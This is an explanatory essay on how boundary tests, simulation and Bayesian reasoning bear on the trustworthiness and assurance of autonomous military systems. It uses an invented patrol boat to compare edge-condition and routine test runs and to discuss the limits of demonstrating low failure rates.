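# Boundary-condition testing and simulation as evidence for the trustworthiness of autonomous military systems

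## What is a boundary test, and what would make a military system trustworthy?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts without continuous human control. Armed forces are developing such machines for land, sea, air and space. Before they send one on a mission, they want to know whether they can rely on it, including in rare conditions, and much of the evidence comes from tests. In a boundary test, testers run the machine, or a computer model of it, at or near the limits of the conditions it was designed for, where its performance may change sharply.

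Boundary tests are attractive because routine runs tend to confirm what everyone expected. Evidence from simulation and boundary tests is sometimes worth more as situations become rarer and less certain, but treating this as a general rule can be badly wrong. Its value depends on the statistics, on how well the simulation matches the real machine, and on the exact claim the evidence is meant to support.

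In the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine. AI is one way to carry out the task, but software made of hand-written rules can also qualify. Autonomy can also be temporary. The guidebook describes a driverless cargo vehicle that finds its own way on a clear road, pulls over when it detects roadworks, waits for a remote operator to steer it through and then carries on alone. Many autonomous systems are not weapons, and US policy reserves the term "autonomous weapon system" for a system that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. In every case, the machine has to respond to changes that a person would otherwise have handled. A boat without a helmsman, for example, has to detect that the weather has turned and adjust, and testers have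 to check that it does.

### Inside the envelope, at its edge, and outside it

An uncrewed patrol boat, invented here as an example, must follow a route through busy coastal water without hitting anything. Its testers count a run as a failure if the boat comes within 50 metres of another vessel. The two variables that matter most are the sea state, a standard scale of roughness from 0 to 9, and how many minutes an enemy jams the satellite-navigation signal.

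Rough water and jamming each make it harder for the boat to locate other vessels, and their effects compound. In rough water, waves return their own radar echoes and small craft disappear into the troughs. During jamming, the boat has to estimate its position from compass, speed and motion sensors, and the error grows over time. Other ships broadcast their positions as coordinates, so a boat that is wrong about its own position also misjudges where they are relative to it. When wave echoes clutter the radar, the boat relies more on those broadcasts, which jamming has made less useful.

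Suppose the owners declare the boat fit for sea states 0 to 5 (state 5 means waves of up to four metres) and for up to 30 minutes of jamming. That is its operational envelope, the set of conditions in which they intend it to work, including weather, terrain, signals, enemy action and mission. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), from the UN's shipping agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), uses the same term for civilian vessels. The code is voluntary and excludes warships, but its vocabulary suits the patrol boat. Operation inside the envelope counts as normal. A ship that cannot stay inside should enter a "fallback state" that its designers defined in advance; the patrol boat might slow down and call an operator. A ship outside the envelope and not in a fallback state is in an "unsafe state".

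A boundary condition is a condition at or near the edge of the envelope, where performance may change sharply. The sharp change may not occur at the declared edge. The Department of Defense describes boundary testing as a search for regions where a model of the system is near its operating limits or where its performance is changing. For example, the patrol boat may handle sea state 5 with a satellite signal, and 30 minutes of jamming in calm seas, yet start to fail at sea state 4 after 20 minutes of jamming. The boat's owners set its declared limits, but testing is needed to find where its performance actually changes. Testers can miss such failures if they push only one variable at a time to its declared limit.

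Edges are also easy to confuse with rare events. The patrol boat shows the difference:

| Situation | Where it lies | What a run there checks |
|---|---|---|
| Sea state 2, no jamming, a ferry crosses ahead | Well inside, common | Everyday competence |
| Sea state 2, no jamming, a half-sunk container drifts ahead | Well inside, rare | Response to an unusual object |
| Sea state 5, 28 minutes of jamming | At the edge | Whether performance holds at the declared limit |
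| Sea state 7, no jamming | Outside, on a variable the owners listed | Whether the boat detects this and falls back |
| Calm sea, false satellite signals in place of jammed ones | Outside, on a variable nobody listed | Whether the boat detects anything wrong at all |

Sea state 5 is an edge condition, but it may occur every week on a coast with hard winters. A drifting container may turn up only once in ten years, in perfect weather and in the middle of the envelope. False signals are the most awkward case, because every reading on the owners' list looks normal. Sound can create a similar gap. Ships signal by horn in fog, and most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet interpret horn signals or radio hails, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*.

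The conditions a system must handle can also change after it is designed. The Department of Defense gives the example of a surveillance aircraft that navigates by satellite. Its designers planned for a low-intensity conflict, but commanders later need it in a war where the enemy denies the satellite signal. The same aircraft must then operate in conditions that were outside its original envelope.

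### Trustworthy, trusted and assured

Whether the patrol boat passes a test is one matter, and whether it deserves reliance is a larger one. A useful definition comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. There David Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, called a system trustworthy to the extent that it meets three conditions:

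1. When people employ it correctly, it dependably does its job well.
2. When people employ it correctly, it dependably avoids doing things nobody wants.
3. The people who are meant to work with it dependably do employ it correctly.

For the patrol boat, doing the job means finishing the patrol while keeping clear of traffic. Unwanted behaviour would include avoiding one ship by swerving across the bow of another, or entering a neighbouring country's waters. The duty officer ashore is responsible for correct employment, and must not send the boat out in sea state 7 and must respond when it signals for help.

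The condition about people is easy to neglect. Tate points to self-driving cars that expect a person to take decisive action after hours of boredom, which people do very badly. He also cites an older generation of software for reading medical images. It helped physicians identify cancers in controlled experiments, but in clinical practice costs went up, detection did not improve, and patients sometimes fared worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. So a thousand collision-avoidance runs with nobody at the console are evidence only about the boat and its software, and a trial with an officer who knows when trouble is due is not much better.

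Trust is a person's willingness to rely on the machine, which may not match the machine's trustworthiness. Philosophers also distinguish relying on a tool from trusting a moral agent. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts.

A system can be trustworthy without being assured in Tate's sense. He observes that early civil engineers could often put up a bridge without being able to work out what load it would bear, so even a sound bridge could not be assured. People can also trust a system before the evidence justifies it. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicised that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Passengers may well have found that comforting, but it was of no use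 to regulators.

Tate therefore objects to the common talk of "building in" trust as if it were a component. How much confidence is enough depends on who has to decide and what they stand to lose. A boundary test can change how much confidence the person with authority is entitled to have in the patrol boat. It makes the boat itself more trustworthy only if engineers repair what it uncovers, and it should not make anyone trust the boat more than the result warrants. The Department of Defense asks testers for something close to a map of where the system performs well, where it does not, and where nobody can tell yet.

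### Claim, evidence, argument

An assurance case is a written argument that links evidence to a stated claim about a system in a stated context. Safety and cybersecurity engineers have used them for years. For the patrol boat, the claim might be that in sea states 0 to 5, with up to 30 minutes of jamming, fewer than one encounter in a thousand ends with the boat inside the 50-metre limit. The evidence might be 20,000 simulated encounters and 80 live ones. The number of encounters doesn't establish the claim by itself, so engineers must also explain why the results support it. They might argue that the simulated runs cover the whole envelope and that the live runs, which testers placed where the simulation showed performance falling off, came out as predicted, so the simulated failure rate is a fair guide to the real one.

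Setting out the reasoning this way makes it easier to challenge, which is a main reason for doing it. The Department of Defense advises engineers to break a broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to check against evidence. It also advises them to write down possible "defeaters", challenges that would undermine the claim, and to answer each one. An obvious defeater here is that the simulated sea may give a cleaner radar picture than a real one. If so, the 20,000 runs are poor evidence about rough water, and another 20,000 in the same simulation would not improve it.

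A boundary test depends heavily on the argument that connects it to a wider claim. A live run at sea state 5 with 28 minutes of jamming tests one set of conditions once. It supports a claim about easier conditions only with a further premise, for instance that the boat's performance gets steadily worse towards the boundary, so that a pass there implies a pass elsewhere. That premise is reasonable for the strain on a hull but much less safe for AI software. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) warns that AI models commonly depend on operating conditions strongly and in ways that are hard to anticipate. For example, a camera system might cope with a gale but fail in a flat calm with a low sun on the water.

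Different decisions need different cases. A case good enough to let the boat onto a closed test range would not be good enough to send it into a shipping lane. A full case takes time and money to maintain, and the Department of Defense concedes that overall confidence is hard to work out when parts of the case rest on judgement.

### The kinds of test, and why nobody can run them all

Engineers use developmental testing while building a system to find faults and check the design against its specification. Operational testing assesses whether the system and its human users can accomplish the mission in realistic conditions. At this stage, US testers judge the system's effectiveness and suitability, as well as its survivability and lethality where those apply. Good developmental results do not guarantee good operational results. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington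 think tank, cautioned that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with operational performance.

Evidence also differs in how much of the test is real. In a live trial, the actual machine runs in a physical environment. In a simulation, software replaces some or all of it. The Department of Defense calls a test virtual when the environment is simulated but people often still take part, such as an officer at a console steering among simulated ships. It calls a test constructive when models replace the forces as well. It recommends starting with mostly constructive tests and adding virtual and live elements as the system matures. Testers can look for boundary conditions in live, virtual and constructive tests.

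The reason for leaning on simulation is largely arithmetic. Ten conditions bear on the patrol boat's task: sea state, jamming, wind, current, visibility and light, together with the number, size, speed and bearing of the vessels nearby. Give each of them just five levels. The number of combinations is five multiplied by itself ten times over:

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

That is about 9.8 million combinations. If each live run takes an hour and the boat runs nonstop, trying every combination once takes more than 1,100 years.

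With one second per run and a thousand processors, a simulator could cover this crude grid in under three hours, which is close to exhaustive testing. But waves arrive in a different order each time, so one run per combination is weak evidence, and a hundred repeats bring the total to almost a billion runs. The five levels are also coarse. If the boat passes with 15 minutes of jamming and fails with 22.5, its performance drops somewhere in between, and the grid cannot show where. Ten conditions are also few. Twenty would give about 95 trillion combinations, which would take the same processors some 3,000 years at one run each. The Department of Defense puts the realistic number for an autonomous system at billions to trillions, once testers allow for weather, terrain, background traffic, threats and friendly forces.

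Testers can therefore try only a sample of the possible situations. Even a large simulation campaign, a planned series of runs that varies the conditions systematically, covers a small share of them. Repeating one easy run a thousand times shows how much the boat's behaviour varies in that situation, but not how it behaves in others. Boundary testing is one way to choose which situations to test.

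### What war changes

Nearly all of this would also apply to a driverless car, but in war an opponent picks the conditions. An enemy who learns that the patrol boat goes astray after 20 minutes of jamming will jam it for 25. This complicates the operational profile, which is the testers' estimate of how often each kind of situation will occur in real use. They can estimate the frequency of weather conditions from records, but the frequency of enemy actions depends partly on the boat itself, because a condition that was rare in peacetime becomes common once an enemy discovers that it works. The Department of Defense warns that adversaries can disrupt or deny data links or fill them with false information, and can deceive machine-learning components with small, clever changes to their inputs. With no operator aboard, the usual human check for such errors may be missing.

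Testers also have limited information about this opponent. The Department of Defense acknowledges that data on how adversaries would behave in a future conflict are unavailable, whereas a carmaker can record millions of kilometres of ordinary traffic. Adversary nations also conceal their plans and mislead observers about their capabilities. The 30-minute jamming limit in the patrol boat's envelope would therefore be partly a guess based on intelligence, and passing a test at that limit might not show that the boat can handle the jamming it would actually face.

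Classification also restricts who may see test data, and manufacturers sometimes withhold key data from government evaluators as proprietary. Cools and Maathuis (2024), in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies bearing on autonomous weapons, add that states may be reluctant to share details of what their systems can do, which creates uncertainty even among allies. Boundary-test results are especially sensitive. The patrol boat's owners need a chart of where it begins to fail, but an enemy who obtained that chart would know how long to jam. Armed forces therefore have good reason to withhold the results that could do most to justify confidence, which leaves outside reviewers with little to check.

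## Why can one test in a rare situation tell us more than many routine ones?

The idea that test evidence is more useful in rarer and less certain situations comes from research on how people learn to trust each other. A short calculation with the patrol boat shows why this is often right, and changing a few numbers gives cases where it is wrong.

### From strain tests to a rescue dog

Psychologists who study couples use the term "strain test" for a situation in which the best outcome for one partner requires a sacrifice from the other. For example, Sally gets a wonderful job offer across the country, and Harry would have to uproot his life to go with her. If he agrees, Sally learns something about his motives. If the job were ten minutes away, she would learn very little from his agreement, because he might agree whether or not he cared much about her. The example comes from *Trust and Responsiveness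 in Strain-Test Situations* (Shallcross and Simpson, 2012), which reported on 92 couples filmed discussing requests of this kind.

People can still misread a strain test. In the same experiment, partners who were initially more trusting overestimated how much the other person had accommodated them, compared with trained coders' ratings. This is a reason to set the patrol boat's 50-metre criterion before the run and to have someone other than the builders score the result.

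Sally wants to know Harry's character, which includes how he would act in situations that have not come up yet. Rempel, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, distinguishes between expectations about a partner's specific behaviour, beliefs about the partner's stable dispositions, and faith in the partner's motives. People face a similar problem with machines. According to the review *Trust in automation* (2004), trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity and unanticipated situations make a complete understanding impractical.

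In *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2018) applied the idea to autonomous systems. Reliability and accuracy are central to Devitt's account. A sailor, for example, trusts a compass to do one task, which is to keep pointing to magnetic north as the ship rolls. But people also trust a rescue dog to dig through an avalanche, even if the dog has never seen one. The dog can be relied on to cope when its task changes, and Devitt calls this adaptability "a higher order reliability".

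This account of what makes a machine trustworthy suggests that testers can observe adaptability only in unusual conditions, but it doesn't establish how much a good result there should count. To judge that, they need to compare how likely the result would be from a machine that deserves trust and from one that doesn't.

### The patrol boat, sound or flawed

Suppose the testers are considering whether the boat is sound and copes well without the satellite signal, or flawed, with a software fault that makes its position estimate drift too quickly when the signal disappears. A run is one patrol with about ten encounters, and the boat fails the run if it breaks the 50-metre limit in any of them.

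On a routine patrol, the satellite signal rarely disappears for long, so the fault seldom matters. In this made-up example, a sound boat passes a routine test with probability 0.99 and a flawed one with probability 0.97. In a boundary test, with sea state 5 and 28 minutes of jamming, those probabilities fall to 0.90 and 0.30.

If 100 sound boats and 100 flawed boats each make one edge run, about 90 of the sound boats and 30 of the flawed ones will pass. Of those 120 boats, 90 are sound, which is 75%. Someone who was 50% confident that a boat was sound before its run should therefore be 75% confident after it passes.

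The general version is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds (a probability of 75% is odds of 3 to 1):

P(sound | pass) / P(flawed | pass) = [P(pass | sound) / P(pass | flawed)] × [P(sound) / P(flawed)]

The vertical bar means "given". The middle fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the result is if the boat is sound as if it is flawed. The last fraction is the odds before the test. For an edge pass, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, so even odds become 3 to 1.

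A routine pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.97, or about 1.02, and raises confidence from 50% to only 50.5%. If the runs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, and the number of routine passes that match one edge pass is

n = ln 3 / ln(0.99 / 0.97) ≈ 53.8

It takes 54 routine passes in a row to provide as much evidence that a boat is sound as one pass in an edge test. Routine passes are weak evidence because flawed boats also pass 97% of routine runs. Even if a sound boat never failed a routine run, the likelihood ratio of a pass would be only 1 / 0.97, or about 1.03, and the testers would still need 37 passes in a row to match one edge test.

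The formula generously assumes that the tests are independent. If all 54 patrols take place in the same calm week, in the same strait, with the same few ferries, the later ones add less evidence than the formula implies. Passing two independent tests at the edge would raise confidence from 50% to 90%, but if the flawed boat can cope with waves from ahead, a second run into the same waves adds almost nothing.

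A failure changes confidence more than a pass does. Among the 200 imaginary boats, 10 sound ones and 70 flawed ones fail the edge run, so a failure there has a likelihood ratio of 1/7 and lowers confidence from 50% to 12.5%. A routine failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.03, or 1/3, and lowers confidence from 50% to 25%. One routine failure exactly cancels one edge pass and roughly cancels 53 routine passes. Even a sound boat has a 42% chance of failing at least once in 54 patrols.

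The result also depends on how confident the testers were before the test. If they were 10% confident that the boat was sound, passing an edge test raises their confidence to only 25%. If they were 95% confident, failing one lowers it to 73%, which is a large drop but still leaves the boat more likely sound than not. People often react more strongly than that. Devitt observes that a single error can destroy the trust a machine has earned through many good results, and gives the example of an image classifier that labelled wavy lines as a starfish. With the patrol boat's numbers, losing all trust after one error would be an overreaction. It would be more reasonable if sound machines almost never made that error.

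### Risky predictions and severe tests

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory gains support by surviving serious attempts to refute it, and that it should make predictions that could easily be wrong. *A Bayesian perspective on severity* (van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers, 2022) illustrates this with an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One theory predicts that it will rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts which three days. There are 4,060 ways to choose three wet days in a 30-day month, and the second theory allows only one of them. Most people would be far more impressed if the second theory's prediction came true than if the first's did.

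The prediction that the boat will complete a routine patrol is a bit like the prediction of three wet days, because it would probably come true even if the boat were flawed. Predicting that the boat will pass a test in sea state 5 with 28 minutes of jamming is riskier.

The philosopher Deborah Mayo has turned Popper's idea into a statistical requirement. In *Severe Testing* (Mayo 2025), data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, the hypothesis would have done less well on the test had it been false. Here that probability is the chance that a flawed boat fails, which is 0.70 for the edge run and 0.03 for a single routine run. Researchers have begun to apply the same standard to AI. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) treats the claim that an algorithm predicts what it is supposed to predict as a scientific hypothesis,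 and proposes a test that algorithms without this property would probably fail.

Severity and the likelihood ratio usually agree, but they are different quantities. Passing 54 routine runs has the same likelihood ratio as passing one edge run, about 3. Yet a flawed boat would fail at least one of those 54 runs with probability 0.81, compared with 0.70 for the edge run, so the routine campaign is the more severe test by Mayo's measure. A sound boat is also more likely to fail the routine campaign, with probability 0.42 compared with 0.10 for the edge run. By severity alone, about 40 routine passes would match one edge pass.

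Statisticians disagree about which quantity matters once the data are in. Mayo objects that likelihood ratios ignore how the testers got the result. Suppose the builders make up to three edge runs and announce a pass as soon as the boat manages one. The chance that they announce a pass for a flawed boat is now 66%, and the severity of the test drops from 0.70 to 0.34. Someone who heard only "it passed at the edge" and used a likelihood ratio of 3 would be badly misled. Accounting for the builders' method gives a ratio of 0.999 / 0.657, or about 1.5, so confidence should rise from 50% to 60%.

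This selective reporting does not refute the use of likelihood ratios, since a careful analyst would either ask for all the runs or model how the builders chose which to announce. The deeper disagreement is over cases where testers report every run but stop when the results look good. Van Dongen and colleagues accept that stopping this way does not change the likelihood ratio, and argue that severity belongs in the choice of hypotheses and the design of the experiment. Both views give a military buyer reason to have the testers write down the number of runs and the pass criterion in advance.

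Mayo's other objection is more damaging to the patrol-boat calculation. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses, and both may be wrong. Seeing one white swan refutes the hypothesis that all swans are black, but it is poor evidence that exactly 90% of them are white. Similarly, passing a test at the edge of the boat's operating conditions is evidence against only one kind of flaw.

Suppose there is another possible fault, which makes the boat blind to objects without an engine or a radio. A boat with this fault handles jamming as well as a sound one. Let the testers begin with 50% confidence that the boat is sound, 25% that it has the navigation fault and 25% that it is blind to drifting objects. After an edge pass, they should be 60% confident that the boat is sound, not 75%. The probability of the navigation fault falls to 10%, but the probability of blindness to drifting objects *rises*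 to 30%, because the test has removed one of its competitors. (A machine that its makers designed to behave well under test, which Devitt also imagines, would be an even worse competitor.)

van Dongen and colleagues have an objection to Mayo in return. In one of Mayo's examples, engineers take 100 readings of a plant's cooling water and get an average of 152 degrees Fahrenheit, where 153 would be an emergency. Mayo's formula assigns a severity of only 0.16 to the claim that the water has passed 153 degrees. The critics point out that the answer is the same whether the water is normally at 150 degrees or at 100. If it is normally at 100, a reading of 152 is obviously alarming. They conclude that testers can't judge severity without naming the plausible alternatives. The patrol boat supports both sides here: the testers do need to name alternatives, and they go wrong if they name too few.

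### Choosing a test before knowing the result

Testers have to decide which run to make before they know how it will turn out, so they need an average over the possible outcomes. One such average is the expected information gain, the amount by which a test should reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the probability of "yes" and the unit is the bit. It is 1 bit when p is 50% and zero when the answer is certain.

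The testers begin at 50%, with 1 bit of uncertainty about the boat. If it passes an edge run, they move to 75% and 0.81 bits of uncertainty remain. If it fails, they move to 12.5% and 0.54 bits remain. They expect a pass with probability 0.60, the average of 0.90 and 0.30, so the expected remaining uncertainty is 0.60 × 0.81 + 0.40 × 0.54 ≈ 0.70 bits, and the expected gain is about 0.30 bits. The same calculation gives a gain of 0.004 bits for a routine run, so an edge run is expected to provide about 77 times as much information.

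This figure is higher than 54 because it includes the chance of an informative failure. On the measure that van Dongen and colleagues prefer, the average absolute value of the log likelihood ratio, an edge run is worth about 34 routine runs. The number depends on the measure, but an edge run is worth far more than a routine one on all of them. It would still be the wrong choice if it cost a hundred times as much, as a live trial that might wreck the boat conceivably could.

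Testers can learn more from a run by predicting a specific result instead of just a pass. In an invented medical example, van Dongen and colleagues compare a vague hypothesis about two treatments (one succeeds less than half the time, the other more than half) with a specific one (20 to 30% and 70 to 80%). When the data fit, four patients per treatment support the specific hypothesis slightly more strongly than twenty per treatment support the vague one. If the success rates fall outside the narrow ranges, the specific hypothesis quickly loses its support. For the patrol boat, engineers could predict how far its position estimate will drift in 28 minutes. If a sound boat lands in the predicted range 90% of the time and a flawed one 10% of the time, a reading in that range has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favor of the boat being sound.

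### Rare is not the same as informative

Nothing in Bayes' rule refers to how often a situation occurs. The edge run is informative because sound and flawed boats behave differently in it, and it would be just as informative on a coast where storms and jamming happened every week. Here are five kinds of run, with the testers again choosing between "sound" and "navigation fault" from 50% confidence:

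| Run | Sound boat passes | Flawed boat passes | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 0.004 |
| Half-sunk container ahead, no jamming | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1 | 0 |
| Sea state 5, 28 minutes of jamming | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Sudden squall at close quarters | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| Sea state 5, three hours of jamming, no fallback | 0.02 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.001 |

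The drifting container is the rarest condition on the list. A run with it would be an excellent test for blindness to drifting objects, but it gives no evidence about the navigation fault. Three hours of jamming is far more extreme than 28 minutes, but it yields almost no information because nearly every boat fails. A pass would have a likelihood ratio of 2, but the testers would hardly ever see one.

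Making conditions harsher therefore helps only up to a point. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, similarly observes in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* that the most useful test points are often near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, rather than deep inside either region. When one car follows another, for instance, sudden braking is harmless at most distances and speeds, and the useful runs are those in which a slightly shorter gap would mean a collision.

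In mature systems, tests in rare conditions tend to be more informative than routine ones. Developers run their machines in common conditions every day and repair what goes wrong, so the remaining faults are mostly in conditions they seldom see. An early prototype has not yet been through this repeated use and repair. If it passed only half its routine patrols, routine runs would be both cheap and informative, and it would make sense to start there.

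### Uncertain about what?

The "less certain" part of the thesis is ambiguous. In the squall, the outcome is as uncertain as it can be, but sound and flawed boats have the same even chance of passing, so the result doesn't help us tell them apart. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, borrows a comparison from the philosopher Ernest Sosa. An archer's arrow may hit the bullseye because of the archer's skill or because a gust of wind pushed it there, and the archer deserves credit only for a shot that succeeds through skill.

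In most real tests, the result is uncertain both because testers have doubts about the system and because chance plays a part. Before the edge run, the testers have 0.97 bits of uncertainty about whether the boat will pass. About 0.30 of those bits come from their doubt about the boat, and the rest come from luck in the waves and the traffic. They can expect to learn only those 0.30 bits about the boat from the run. If they were already 99% sure the boat was sound, they would expect to learn a twentieth as much, even though the sea would be just as unpredictable.

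Uncertainty about the pass rates further weakens the evidence from a rare test. The testers may have good records of how boats perform on routine patrols, but the figures 0.90 and 0.30 are estimates for conditions that few boats have met. A flawed boat may pass the edge run with probability 0.30, or the fault may matter less than engineers think and the true figure may be 0.80. If both are equally likely, the testers should use the average, 0.55. The likelihood ratio of a pass then drops from 3 to about 1.6, and a pass raises confidence to 62% instead of 75%. The rarer a situation is, the less people tend to know about how a flawed machine would behave in it, which counts against the thesis that one rare test can tell us more than many routine ones. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by planting known faults in a simulated boat and counting how often it passes, provided the simulation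 is good enough.

### How much does a rare failure matter?

Suppose the testers want to know how often the boat will fail in service, not which kind of boat they have. Rare situations then count for less, because each contributes its frequency multiplied by the chance of failure when it occurs. If the edge condition arises on one patrol in a thousand and all others are routine, a flawed boat's overall failure rate is

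0.999 × 0.03 + 0.001 × 0.70 ≈ 3.07%

Only about 2% of the boat's failures happen at the edge. If engineers improved only its edge performance, to match a sound boat's, its overall failure rate would drop from 3.07% to 3.01%. If they improved only its routine performance, the rate would drop to 1.07%. A situation that arises on one patrol in a thousand can't add more than a tenth of a percentage point to the failure rate, even if the boat fails every time.

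Testers who deliberately seek out hard conditions have to correct for overrepresenting them. If half of a flawed boat's test runs are at the edge, it will fail 36.5% of all its test runs, which is twelve times its failure rate in service. DNV recommends weighting each result by how likely its conditions are in normal operation. Even then, showing that a failure rate is very low takes far more runs than choosing between two hypotheses.

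One reply is that some failures are worse than others. A routine failure might mean passing a yacht at 45 metres, while a failure in rough water with no satellite signal might mean a collision and drowned sailors. If an edge failure does a hundred times as much harm as a routine one, edge failures make up about 2% of the flawed boat's failures but cause about 70% of the harm. Devitt similarly argues that a robot that drops one vegetable in ten may be acceptable on a farm, but a rescue robot that drops one child in ten is not, even if both run similar software.

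High stakes are a good reason to test rare and dangerous conditions, but they don't make the tests more informative. A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way, even when lives are at stake. Higher stakes make a run with a ratio of 3 worth paying more for, because the decision that depends on it matters more.

### When the enemy chooses

A stronger reply, which applies mainly to war, is that an enemy who knows the boat's weakness can make long periods of jamming common. The calculation above used a fixed rate of one patrol in a thousand, as if jamming were a natural condition like fog.

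If the enemy produces the edge condition on half of all patrols, a flawed boat fails 36.5% of the time and a sound one 5.5%. The difference between them grows from about two percentage points in peacetime to 31. The 36.5% figure, which was misleading as a peacetime failure rate, is now the correct one. Even if the enemy produces the edge condition on only about 4% of patrols, it causes half of the flawed boat's failures.

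A good record from before the enemy interfered offers little protection. Devitt describes a tank crew about to fire at a building. The enemy has taken over the crew's data feed and sends a fabricated report of civilians in front of the building. By coincidence, there are civilians there. The crew's belief is true and comes from a usually reliable feed, but they would have believed the same thing if the street had been empty. Following the philosopher Robert Nozick, Devitt says that they don't *know* it, because their belief does not track the facts. A commander who relies on the flawed boat's peacetime record is in a similar position, because the record would look nearly as good whether or not the boat could handle jamming.

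The argument has limits, because an enemy has to find the weakness and be able to exploit it. Jamming is fairly easy to produce, but it reveals the transmitter's position. A navy can't create sea state 5, but it can wait for a storm. The boat's owners can keep it in port on rough days when they expect jamming, which protects the boat but gives up the patrol. A drifting container and a jammed signal may be equally rare today, but only jamming is likely to become common because the boat handles it badly. For wartime use, testers should therefore weight conditions by how easily an enemy could cause or exploit them.

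The same reasoning weakens the evidence from a pass. If the boat handles 28 minutes of jamming well, a competent enemy will stop jamming it and try something else, such as false satellite signals. The owners would then have good evidence about how the boat handles jamming, which it no longer faces, and perhaps none about how it handles the new attack.

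## How low a failure rate can tests demonstrate?

A few test runs at boundary conditions can distinguish a patrol boat that works properly from one with a known kind of fault. Estimating how often the boat will fail in service takes thousands of runs, even if the boat fails in none of them.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose the boat fails any given patrol with probability p, and that the outcome of one patrol has no bearing on the next. The chance of n clean patrols in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the boat would get through 2,995 patrols without a failure just under 5% of the time. Testers who see 2,995 clean patrols can therefore say with 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 patrol in 1,000. The general rule is

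n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

so a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean patrols. The 95% describes the test: a boat that misses the target would get through at most one time in twenty.

One boat making one patrol a day would need more than eight years to complete 2,995 patrols. If all 80 live encounters in the assurance case sketched earlier were clean, they would show only that the boat fails in fewer than about 3.7% of encounters. A boat that fails 1 patrol in 10,000, ten times better than the target, still has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 2,995 patrols, and so of failing the test. A plan that tolerates one failure needs about 4,740 patrols.

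The rule holds only if testers pick the patrols at random from the operational profile, so that each kind of situation appears as often as it will in service. The patrols must also be independent. Ten encounters on the same patrol share the same sea and the same position error, so 3,000 encounters from 300 patrols could provide as little evidence as 300 independent ones, which would raise the bound from 0.1% to 1%. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

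### Rates beyond the reach of testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why this approach breaks down at very low failure rates. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considers a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, a typical requirement for life-critical software. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure.

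Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will run another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After a thousand failure-free hours, the program has a 50% chance of running another thousand without failure. Establishing the same chance for a billion hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

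Fixing faults during testing doesn't close the gap, because the common faults show up first and the rest take longer to appear. In test data from a command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found that the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement of a small experimental program as its bugs were fixed. They estimated that the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but that finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

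Engineers also try to achieve low failure rates by running several programs, written by separate teams, and using the majority output. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and fail independently, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli point out that feasible tests cannot establish independence at that level. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, yet the true rate would be hundreds of times higher than if the programs failed independently. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, more than one version failed on the same input far more often than independent failures would explain.

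Simulation allows many more patrols to be tested in the time available. At one second per patrol, a thousand processors can simulate three billion patrols in about 35 days, which is arithmetically enough to bound a failure rate at one in a billion. That bound would apply only to the simulated boat. If the simulator fails to reproduce a fault that causes a real failure on one patrol in a million, the real boat fails a thousand times as often as the bound allows. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) distinguish sampling error, which more runs reduce, from the simulator's bias, which only a better simulator reduces.

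Armed forces may not need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology that protects a crew from the enemy conflicts with the simple design that protects it from the system's own faults. For an uncrewed patrol boat, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 may be low enough.

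### Starting from what engineers already know

Engineers usually know something about a machine before its trials begin. They may have checked its emergency-stop software line by line, or built similar boats that worked well. An ordinary Bayesian analysis can use that knowledge, but it requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and few could defend such detailed choices. When tests produce no failures, the result also depends heavily on the probabilities they made up.

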